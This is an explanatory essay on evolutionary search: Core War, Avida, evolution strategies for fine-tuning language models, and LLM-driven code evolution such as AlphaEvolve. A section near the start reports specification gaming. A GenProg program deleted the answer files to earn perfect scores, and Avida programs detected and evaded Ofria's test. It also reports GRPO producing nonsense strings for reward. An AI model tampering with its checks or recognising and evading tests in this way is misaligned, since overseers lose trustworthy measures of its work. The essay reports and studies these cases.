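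As the warriors got better at the game, their behaviour changed less from round to round. This is partly built into the method, because each new champion is a smaller share of a growing set of opponents. The hundredth champion would be only one opponent in a hundred. More unexpectedly, separate runs drifted towards similar behaviour, though their code remained as varied as before. This suggests that Core War has a good general-purpose strategy and that selection pushes different lineages towards it. The trend is weak and shows up only in the average of many runs, so the warriors may be far from settling on one strategy.

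### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Even if selection can climb steadily to the highest score, the winner may not be what the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, many of which illustrate this problem.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. To get them to walk, he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over instead of walking, and some added a somersault to go further. Sims solved the problem by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

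GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, had a worse failure. In one experiment, it scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were obviously still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring program gave every candidate full marks when the files were missing.

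Some flaws persist after a designer has noticed them and tried to fix them. Charles Ofria wanted to study Avida programs without letting them become faster at reproducing. He set the system to pause at every mutation, test the mutant separately and delete it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Because the test always used the same inputs, programs had evolved that stopped reproducing whenever those inputs appeared. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. Programs then evolved that performed their speed-increasing tasks only some of the time, so one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates in the main population and removing any program that exceeded its ancestors' rate.

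Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't tell from the collection how often such failures happen. None of the failures required an intelligent program, only a flaw in the test and mutations that happened to exploit it. Ofria could repair his test because he knew exactly what he wanted to measure, and reproduction rate is easy to count. Nobody has such a clear measure of general intelligence. A designer who rewarded a long list of intellectual tasks would have to check that the winners were solving them rather than recognising the test or tampering with the scores.

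### How far this is from general intelligence

The most mind-like ability to evolve in Avida is probably associative learning. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) evolved programs with this ability in environments designed to encourage it. Simple reflexes had to evolve first, and the programs also evolved an internal system of values that reinforced what they learned. This is a considerable achievement for selection acting on random changes to a program that could only copy itself, but sea slugs can also learn by association. The Core War champions can only fight in Core War, and no program in these worlds can hold a conversation, learn an unfamiliar subject or plan its way through a new kind of problem.

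These experiments also used very little computation. One of Lenski and colleagues' populations executed about 10^10 instructions, while Cotra estimated that repeating the evolution of intelligence would take 10^41 operations. Even if each Avida instruction takes hundreds of real operations, that is more than 10^28 times as much computation. Anything like human intelligence would have been very surprising in experiments this small, so its absence is little evidence of what selection could do on a much larger scale.

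The plateaus are better evidence, because several of them were not caused by a lack of computing time. Ray's shrinking programs stayed at their size limits when he let them run longer. The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more programs than the successful populations did, but never evolved it. In Avida, a program that performs all nine rewarded functions can improve only by copying itself more efficiently. A bigger computer would let these worlds run longer but would not give the programs any new problems to solve. Evolving general intelligence would need far more computing power and a much richer supply of problems than these worlds had.

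## Selection compared with gradients for training large networks

The programs in these digital worlds are tiny. To compete with gradient training on today's largest neural networks, selection needs a way to search billions of weights at once. The evolution strategy (ES) has come closest. It moves one network towards the random changes that scored well.

### One step of an evolution strategy

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights. One step has four parts:

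1. Draw N random perturbations, ε₁ to ε_N. Each is a list as long as θ, with entries from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Build N altered networks with weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ is a small number that sets the size of the change, and measure each one's score Rᵢ on the task.
3. Normalise the scores. Subtract the average from each Rᵢ and divide by the standard deviation to get Zᵢ, which is positive for better-than-average networks and negative for the rest.
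4. Average the perturbations, weighted by these normalised scores, and move the original by a multiple α of the result:

θ′ = θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ.

The program then deletes the altered networks and starts again from θ′.

Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, currently 1 and 2, and its score is 10 − (a − 3)² − (b − 1)². It scores 5, and the best possible weights are 3 and 1. With σ = 0.1, four perturbations might give these results:

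| Perturbation | Altered weights | Score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.1, 2.05) | 5.29 | 0.76 |
| (−1, 1) | (0.9, 2.1) | 4.38 | −1.53 |
| (0.5, −1) | (1.05, 1.9) | 5.39 | 1.01 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.95, 1.95) | 4.90 | −0.23 |

The weighted average is (0.73, −0.51). The worst candidate contributes most to it, because its negative score reverses its perturbation. With α = 0.1, the new weights are 1.073 and 1.949, and the score rises to 5.39. The step is within 9 degrees of the steepest uphill direction, even though the method doesn't calculate a slope. Keeping the best candidate would have worked equally well here, but it wouldn't in very large networks.

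### Why billions of weights looked hopeless

Thirty perturbations cover almost none of a space with 7 billion dimensions, although four are enough to cover two dimensions well. Even the best combination of thirty random directions is typically only √(30/7,000,000,000), or about 1/15,000, as steep as the steepest direction.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give an exact formula for the error when the score changes in proportion to the weights. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the average squared error of an estimate from N perturbations, each tested in both directions, is

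(mn + 1)/N

times the squared length of the true gradient. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and 30 perturbations, that is about 560,000 times. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient itself would take some 17 million perturbations, and a large language model has hundreds of such matrices.

### What the workers have to send

ES is attractive because many computers can share the work with very little communication. Each worker starts with the same weights and has the others' random seeds. It tests its own altered network and sends out the score. Once it has all the scores, it regenerates all the perturbations from the seeds and calculates the same update as every other worker. Thirty scores take up about 120 bytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a gradient for 7 billion weights at two bytes per weight.

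ES also needs no backward pass through the network. Gradient training has to store intermediate results for that pass, along with the gradients and other running totals. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *EA4LLM*, estimate that this takes three to eight times the memory of the model, and that each training step takes two to three times the computation of a forward pass. An ES worker needs little more memory than it takes to run the model. Because selection doesn't need gradients, the network can also use integer arithmetic or call an ordinary program partway through.

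Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2017 that ES could train deep networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies about as well as reinforcement learning. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) puts their largest population at 1,440 perturbations, while *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 10,000 or more. The networks had at most a few million weights.

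### Fine-tuning with thirty perturbations

Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30 to fine-tune language models with up to 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a particular task. When the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, developers usually fine-tune with reinforcement learning. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and gradient training makes the model more likely to produce the better-than-average answers.

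The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for all seven models, but searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement-learning run. ES did best on every model. Five of the seven results, in per cent of puzzles solved, were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
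|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

On mathematics problems, ES roughly matched the best published models trained with reinforcement learning. It also raised a 3-billion-weight model's success rate on Sudoku from 2.5 to 69.5 per cent, and a 14-billion-weight model's success rate on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent, but neither test included a comparison with reinforcement learning.

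A further experiment rewarded a model only for giving short answers. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earned a high reward. ES never did this, even without this penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoided it because ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of weight settings, and a trick that works at one setting usually fails at those nearby. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task, and selection can exploit a faulty score, as it did in GenProg.

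ES was also more consistent from run to run. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much as ES's across four runs, but that figure compares the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable ES setting. For the two settings with the highest rewards, the variation differed by a factor of about five.

### How well the results have held up

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than three or four percentage points. The margin was much larger on Countdown with the 1-billion-weight Llama model, where GRPO reached 37.6 per cent and ES 15.2 per cent.

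ES had scored about the same on that model in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, at 16.8 per cent, but their best reinforcement-learning result was 14.9 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well each team got its gradient method to work. The large leads for ES that Qiu and colleagues reported on Countdown may partly reflect weak reinforcement-learning baselines.

Other comparisons found a smaller gap between the two methods. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks separately. After 100 steps, ES was ahead of GRPO on three of the tasks. After 300 steps, it was ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

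Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave both methods the same amount of computation and found that each was better at something different. On four sets of mathematics problems, these were the average percentages solved by a 1.5-billion-weight model:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 77.4 |
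| GRPO | 52.9 | 78.0 |
| ES | 49.9 | 78.9 |
| ES, then GRPO | 52.3 | 79.2 |

GRPO tends to concentrate on the kinds of answer that already succeed, which makes a single attempt more reliable but can rule out unusual solutions. With three other models, Ba and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the chance of success within 16 or 32 attempts in most comparisons. ES mostly avoided this decline, but its gains were small, and it slightly lowered the largest model's average success in one attempt. These results suggest that ES is competitive with reinforcement learning for fine-tuning, but not clearly better.

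### Why so few perturbations are enough

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) explains how thirty perturbations can be enough by dividing each step into a useful part, along the steepest direction, and an irrelevant part at right angles to it. In the simplest case, the useful part has an average length of α, however many perturbations there are, and the irrelevant part has a length of about α√(d/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of perturbations. With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, the irrelevant part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part.

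This works because moving sideways does little harm. The expected gain from a step is roughly

αρG − α²K/(2N).

Here G is the steepness of the slope, ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the scores identify the uphill direction, and K is the score's downward curvature summed over all directions. The second term is the amount by which sideways movement reduces the gain. It shrinks as N grows, and once it is small, extra perturbations add almost nothing. In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, the gain per step levelled off at a population of about 30.

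They also found that for much of the training, all thirty altered networks were worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. This is possible because, with their settings, each altered network of 7 billion weights is about 84 units from the parent, while the parent moves only about 7.6 units per step. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times as large for the altered networks as for the parent's step. Random perturbations in so many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so this damage is similar for all the altered networks. Subtracting the average score removes the shared loss and leaves the differences that show which direction improves the score.

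A genetic algorithm that replaced the parent with the best of these thirty networks would end up with a worse network. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the parent a short distance towards the best one, which improved it, but less than averaging all thirty did. Smaller perturbations produced more networks that beat their parent, but training worked less well because random noise in the scores then hid the differences between directions.

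Other work links the limited harm from sideways movement to the model's earlier training. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that a few sharply curved directions account for most of the improvement. *Neural Thickets* (2026), by Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola, reports that good solutions to many tasks lie densely packed around a trained model's weights. Cognizant, the company whose AI lab did much of this research, says in a 2026 summary that fine-tuning therefore does not require finding a rare solution. On this account, gradient training has already brought the model close to many good solutions, and ES only has to find one of them.

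The number of perturbations needed also depends on how the task is scored. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from conflicting earlier results. One perturbation per step had been enough when the score measured how much probability the model gave to the correct text, but training on right-or-wrong answers often seemed to need about thirty. Right-or-wrong scoring produces many ties, and a tie doesn't show which network is better. If two networks each have an independent 90 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, they get the same mark 82 per cent of the time. Larger batches of questions make ties rarer.

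Cho and Han found that normalising the scores could cause a population of two to fail. Without normalisation, a population of two improved on both of their tasks. A likely reason is that normalising any two unequal scores turns them into +1 and −1, so a chance difference of one question causes as large a step as a real improvement. Cho and Han don't claim that two perturbations are always enough. Normalisation helped in Ba and colleagues' experiments, which used larger populations.

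*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that plain ES is ineffective and unstable for large language models because almost all of each step is at right angles to the best direction. Dailey and colleagues agree that nearly all the movement is irrelevant, but their results show the network can improve anyway. The claim of instability is harder to dismiss, because the irrelevant movement builds up.

### Drift and forgetting

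If most of each step is random, the network's weights should drift like a drunkard's walk. Hoy and colleagues predict that after T steps the network will be about

α√(dT/N)

from its starting point. Their model had about 4 billion weights, and they used α = 0.00075 and 30 perturbations. For 100 steps, the formula gives 87 units, and the measured distance was 87.3. For 400 steps it gives 173, and they measured 173.0. GRPO reached similar accuracy while moving less than 2 units.

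This movement may damage abilities that the training doesn't test. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. With ES, Countdown performance levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its peak. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with ES and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

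Ba and colleagues dispute that drift causes forgetting. Their ES models moved more than 40 times as far as their GRPO models but generally kept their other abilities. Undoing most of the weight changes, starting with the smallest, barely affected performance on the trained task. They suggest that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues saw came from overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a small set of examples (200 in that experiment). Hoy and colleagues also trained on 200 examples per task, so their results fit this explanation. But GRPO models trained on the same small sets didn't forget as much, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole cause. Stopping early helps. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, training for 300 steps per task badly damaged earlier skills, while training for 100 mostly preserved them.

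### A million perturbations on one processor

The drift formula suggests that using more perturbations would also help, but this is slow in ordinary ES. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast when they load a weight once and use it for many calculations, whereas each altered network has its own weights. Sarkar and colleagues solved this with EGGROLL, a method that gives each network a much simpler perturbation.

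For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the simplest version draws one random column of m numbers, a, and another of n numbers, b. The perturbation is every product of an entry of a with an entry of b. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. For an input x, the altered layer calculates

Wx + σa(b·x).

The processor can calculate Wx for the whole population together, and the second term takes little computation. Mathematicians call such a perturbation rank-one. More complex versions sum several such perturbations.

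This made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights and large populations, reaching up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply running the model. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the simplification increases the random error by only 0.098 per cent for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. They also constructed an artificial problem in which rank-one perturbations push the network away from the best solution, so the method isn't safe for every possible score.

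Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned models of the RWKV family, which use little memory per answer and so leave room for many perturbations. On Countdown, with the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35 per cent with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO. EGGROLL also improved a 14-billion-weight model, for which GRPO needed too much memory to run, from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 questions. With Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally well.

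Kaya and Hashemi later improved EGGROLL by testing each perturbation once, instead of in both directions, and comparing its score with the average of the others. With the same training time, their version did significantly better than the original in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments and significantly worse in none.

### Training a network from nothing

All the language models described so far had learned language through gradient training before ES began. Training one from random weights is much harder for ES, partly because each test yields only one score, while gradient training can learn from every word or word fragment in a text. Gradients have less of an advantage in fine-tuning on right-or-wrong answers, because GRPO also gets only one score for each answer.

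ES can train small networks from scratch. Dailey and colleagues trained one with 60,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, using only 16 perturbations per step. The evidence for language models is much weaker. Liu and colleagues trained a model with about a billion weights from a random start, with a population of 30. Its error on the training text fell over 1,000 steps, but the text was at most 10,000 lines from novels. They tested every altered network on 5,000 samples at each step, or 150 million tests in total and about 15,000 for each line. A falling error on so little text, after so many tests, doesn't show that ES could learn language from a large collection with a reasonable amount of computation.

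Sarkar and colleagues directly compared selection with gradient training. They built a small language model that uses only 8-bit whole numbers, which ordinary gradient training can't easily handle, and trained it to predict text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 perturbations per step on a single GPU, the model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, lower than the 3.58 reached by a gradient-trained transformer with the same number of layers and width.

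The two networks had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The gradient run also used a more basic method than developers normally use for language models. Both results are poor, since ordinary file-compression software needs only about 3 bits per byte for English text. ES took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the gradient run. Sarkar and colleagues present this as a way to use extra computing power to get better results when data is scarce. In their test on the same data, a population of two did much worse than the large populations, so the small populations that work for fine-tuning don't show how large a population training from scratch would need.

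## What selection adds when a language model writes the variants

An evolutionary search can also use a trained language model as its mutation operator, without changing the model's weights. In code evolution, the candidates are programs, the language model writes variants of them, and an automatic test scores the variants.

Mutation in Tierra and Avida was blind and would have broken most ordinary code. A language model's edits often run and make sense because the model was trained by gradient descent on an enormous amount of human code and mathematics. The successes of code evolution are therefore poor evidence that blind selection could produce intelligence. They are better evidence that people can improve an evolutionary process, since a stronger language model produces better mutations.

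*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind, built by Google DeepMind. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models and needed millions of samples to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models, needs only thousands of samples, and can evolve hundreds of lines.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change, and a scoring program that runs any candidate and returns one or more numbers. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

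1. It picks a parent from its archive of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration. The archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites with separate subpopulations, so unusual programs can survive beside the best ones.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of a passage to find in the parent and a passage to put in its place. A fast, cheap model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) supplies many ideas, and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) supplies occasional better ones.
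4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and scores the new program. Easy tests come first, so poor programs fail before they use much computing time.
5. It adds promising programs to the archive, where they can become parents.

Novikov and colleagues give an example of an edit to a program that trains an image classifier. The language model's edit increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six so that it can learn more complex features, and adds a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. A random mutation would be extremely unlikely to make the same changes.

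The evolving programs can search for an answer instead of producing one directly, as most of the candidates do in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). Each starts from the best answer so far and has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it. A call to a language model takes a lot of computation, but one call can start a search that goes through millions of possibilities with little computation. Programs that make big, rough improvements tend to win early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments win later.

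### What it has produced

The most famous result from 2025 is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers), which takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Larger matrices can be split into blocks, and the saving repeats at every level of splitting. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, which have five levels, the new method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The program that found it arose through 15 mutations.

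Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, all touching it. The previous record was 592.

The engineering results saved Google money. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a new rule the system found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important step in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, so the system slightly sped up the training of its own mutation operator.

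Novikov and colleagues call such gains "moderate" and say each round of feedback takes months. If every round took three months and cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years. A shorter training run also makes Gemini better at proposing edits only if somebody uses the saved time to train a better model.

By May 2026, engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design Google's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it had found better rules for managing a memory cache, a job that had taken people months. It had cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. It had also helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88 per cent of power-grid problems, up from 14 per cent. The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

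These are real improvements, but they don't show how much selection contributed. An engineer could also have asked the same language model for thousands of independent answers and kept the best.

### Searching without selecting parents

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested that alternative on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same plain problem description and a budget of $20 per problem.

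ShinkaEvolve was compared with two much simpler methods. Random sampling repeatedly gives the model the same prompt. Sequential sampling works in generations of 20 programs. After the first generation, each prompt also includes three programs, with their scores, chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully. Neither method favours high-scoring parents, and scores decide only which program wins at the end.

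| Problem (and whether a higher or lower number is better) | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
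| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Spacing of 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Random sampling won on two, tied on two and lost on five. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have decided some of these results. They suggest that choosing parents by fitness made little difference at this budget, and that building on earlier programs may have helped a little. The two sampling methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

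Results in other areas were similar. On ten hard scheduling and routing problems like those in programming contests, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight when each method could write 50 programs. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six, but random sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two.

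### Hints and better formulations

The instructions people give the system often matter more than its search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. With that prompt it found its best packing in all three runs, but with a plain description it did so in only one of three. If one system in a comparison gets better hints, its better results can therefore come from human expertise rather than from its search method.

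A hint can greatly improve the results even when it doesn't include a method. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets. A set of points in a finite plane of q² points is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve first found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. After the researchers told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, it immediately found sets of that order. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of some 94,000.

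Reformulating the problem can help more than any of the searches. The uncertainty inequality concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform (a description of its frequencies) can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve's version built the function from four standard pieces, and the search improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight pieces and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. With this formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, again for $20. That gain was about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

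A person made that change, and none of the three systems could have, because the scoring program fixes the form of the answer. Gideoni and colleagues therefore describe code evolution as only a confined form of open-ended search. Clune's plan for generated environments would require a system to change its problems as well as its answers.

### Evolved agents that lost to a vote

Code evolution can also design agents. Gideoni and colleagues compared three ways of designing a program that calls a small language model up to ten times to answer a question from the AIME mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve and another evolutionary system, ADAS, each tested dozens of designs, and random sampling tested 50. Each method chose its best design using the 30 questions from 2024, each asked three times.

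On the 2025 questions, all the winning designs did worse than a majority vote, which takes the most common of the model's five or ten answers to the same question. The designs' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two years, while the majority vote's fell by about 5.

The likely cause is noise in the scores. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 repeats of the questions to reduce the random variation in a typical design's score to half a point. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three repeats, so the best of 50 equally good designs would look about 5 points better than it was. Better scoring fixed much of the problem, which more elaborate search had not done. When the researchers retested the most promising designs with more repeats, random sampling found one that did about as well as a majority vote of ten.

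### What changes during a run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined how programs improve during a run. They recorded 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest tasks. Each run had 100 rounds.

The best program descended from the starting one through a median of six edits on the mathematical tasks and four on the others. Most rounds went into branches that did not lead to the best program. But blind evolution wastes far more attempts. In Avida, each of Lenski and colleagues' populations went through about 12 million programs.

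The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, such as a step size or a time limit. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score. To measure how much the adjustments mattered, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their settings with a standard automatic method, using only 24 tests per program. On 13 of 15 mathematical programs, this matched or beat the best score from the whole run. In one case, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. On these tasks, the language model seems to have supplied most of the useful structure fairly early, and a method that needs much less computation could have tuned the settings.

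The systems also kept restoring code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of the repetition may be useful, since a line that fails in one program can work in another, but it suggests that the language models were often retrying the same code without making progress.

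Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the prompt from each one ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score. So a breakthrough usually didn't depend on one lucky answer. But the prompts contained programs that the search had already found, so this doesn't show that the model could have done as well from the start.

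### The case for keeping the loop

Selection should help most when a solution is many steps beyond what the model can write in one answer. Suppose a solution needs 15 improvements, each of which raises the score, and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each one right. A search that keeps every improvement needs about 300 attempts, while asking for all 15 at once would take about 3 × 10^19 attempts. If the model has a 9 in 10 chance of getting each one right, the step-by-step search takes about 17 attempts, and asking for all 15 at once takes about five. In this simplified calculation, a better language model makes selection less useful on any given problem, but lets the step-by-step search solve harder problems.

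The $20 comparison may therefore have used too easy a test or too small a budget. In 11 dimensions, the cheap searches fitted at most 438 spheres around a central one, far below the 592 that mathematicians already knew how to fit and the 593 that AlphaEvolve reached. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so selection can't explain the whole gap.

Novikov and colleagues tested the loop directly on sphere arrangements and matrix multiplication. They gave the language model the same starting program every time, instead of programs from the archive, and got much worse results for the same amount of computation. This is the best evidence that the loop matters. But the test removed inheritance as well as selection, so it shows the value of building on earlier programs more clearly than the value of choosing them by fitness. Sequential sampling removes only the preference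 for high-scoring parents.

Other comparisons suggest that the details of the loop can matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that did better than ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. In the Core War experiments, the search did worse without the MAP-Elites grid.

The language model's ability matters too. On an easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much, so solving the problem with the cheap model cost less. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing the two sometimes worked better than using the expensive model alone, perhaps because the cheap one added variety.

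Gideoni and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger budgets. They cite *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026), by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple form of code evolution was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. That counts against elaborate methods, but the simple method was still code evolution. The evidence so far supports keeping earlier programs and building on them, and gives much less support to complicated rules for choosing which programs to build on.

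### New mathematics from a single prompt

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems with a solution or partial progress in *On mass-produced math*, out of about 4,000 that the company tried. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computation cost between $100 and $1,000 per result.

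Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, which AlphaEvolve was not designed to produce. It searches for particular objects, such as a packing or a set of points, and a good example can't prove that a statement is true in every case. When AlphaEvolve found a promising general construction for a problem about sets of lines, Georgiev and colleagues used two other AI systems to prove that the construction worked. They judged AlphaEvolve best at finding new combinations of standard ideas, and "likely not the right tool" for problems that need a deep new insight.

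So people no longer need an evolutionary loop around a language model to get new mathematics on a large scale. The new results may still have involved trial and error. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objects that OpenAI didn't explain its procedure, including whether it was iterative. An agent that works for hours on one prompt can try many approaches and abandon those that fail. The model then does the selecting itself, without an archive or a fixed rule for choosing parents.

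The comparison also mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the model. AlphaEvolve's 2025 records came from Gemini 2.0, which is much older than the model OpenAI used. A fair test would give one model the same problems and budget, with and without the loop.

### The need for an automatic score

Novikov and colleagues consider AlphaEvolve's main limitation to be that it needs an automatic evaluator. The system can improve a program that runs in seconds, but not a chemical process if a person has to carry out each experiment.

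Even in mathematics, an accurate test may be a poor guide for a search. Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, is a reliable test, and 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with complete Lean proofs. But a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which failed attempts came closest, so the search has nothing to guide it towards a proof unless somebody finds a way to give credit for partial ones. Georgiev and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they wanted to arrange cylinders so that every pair touched. Scoring an arrangement by the distances between the cylinders worked better than counting how many touched, because it rewarded near misses.

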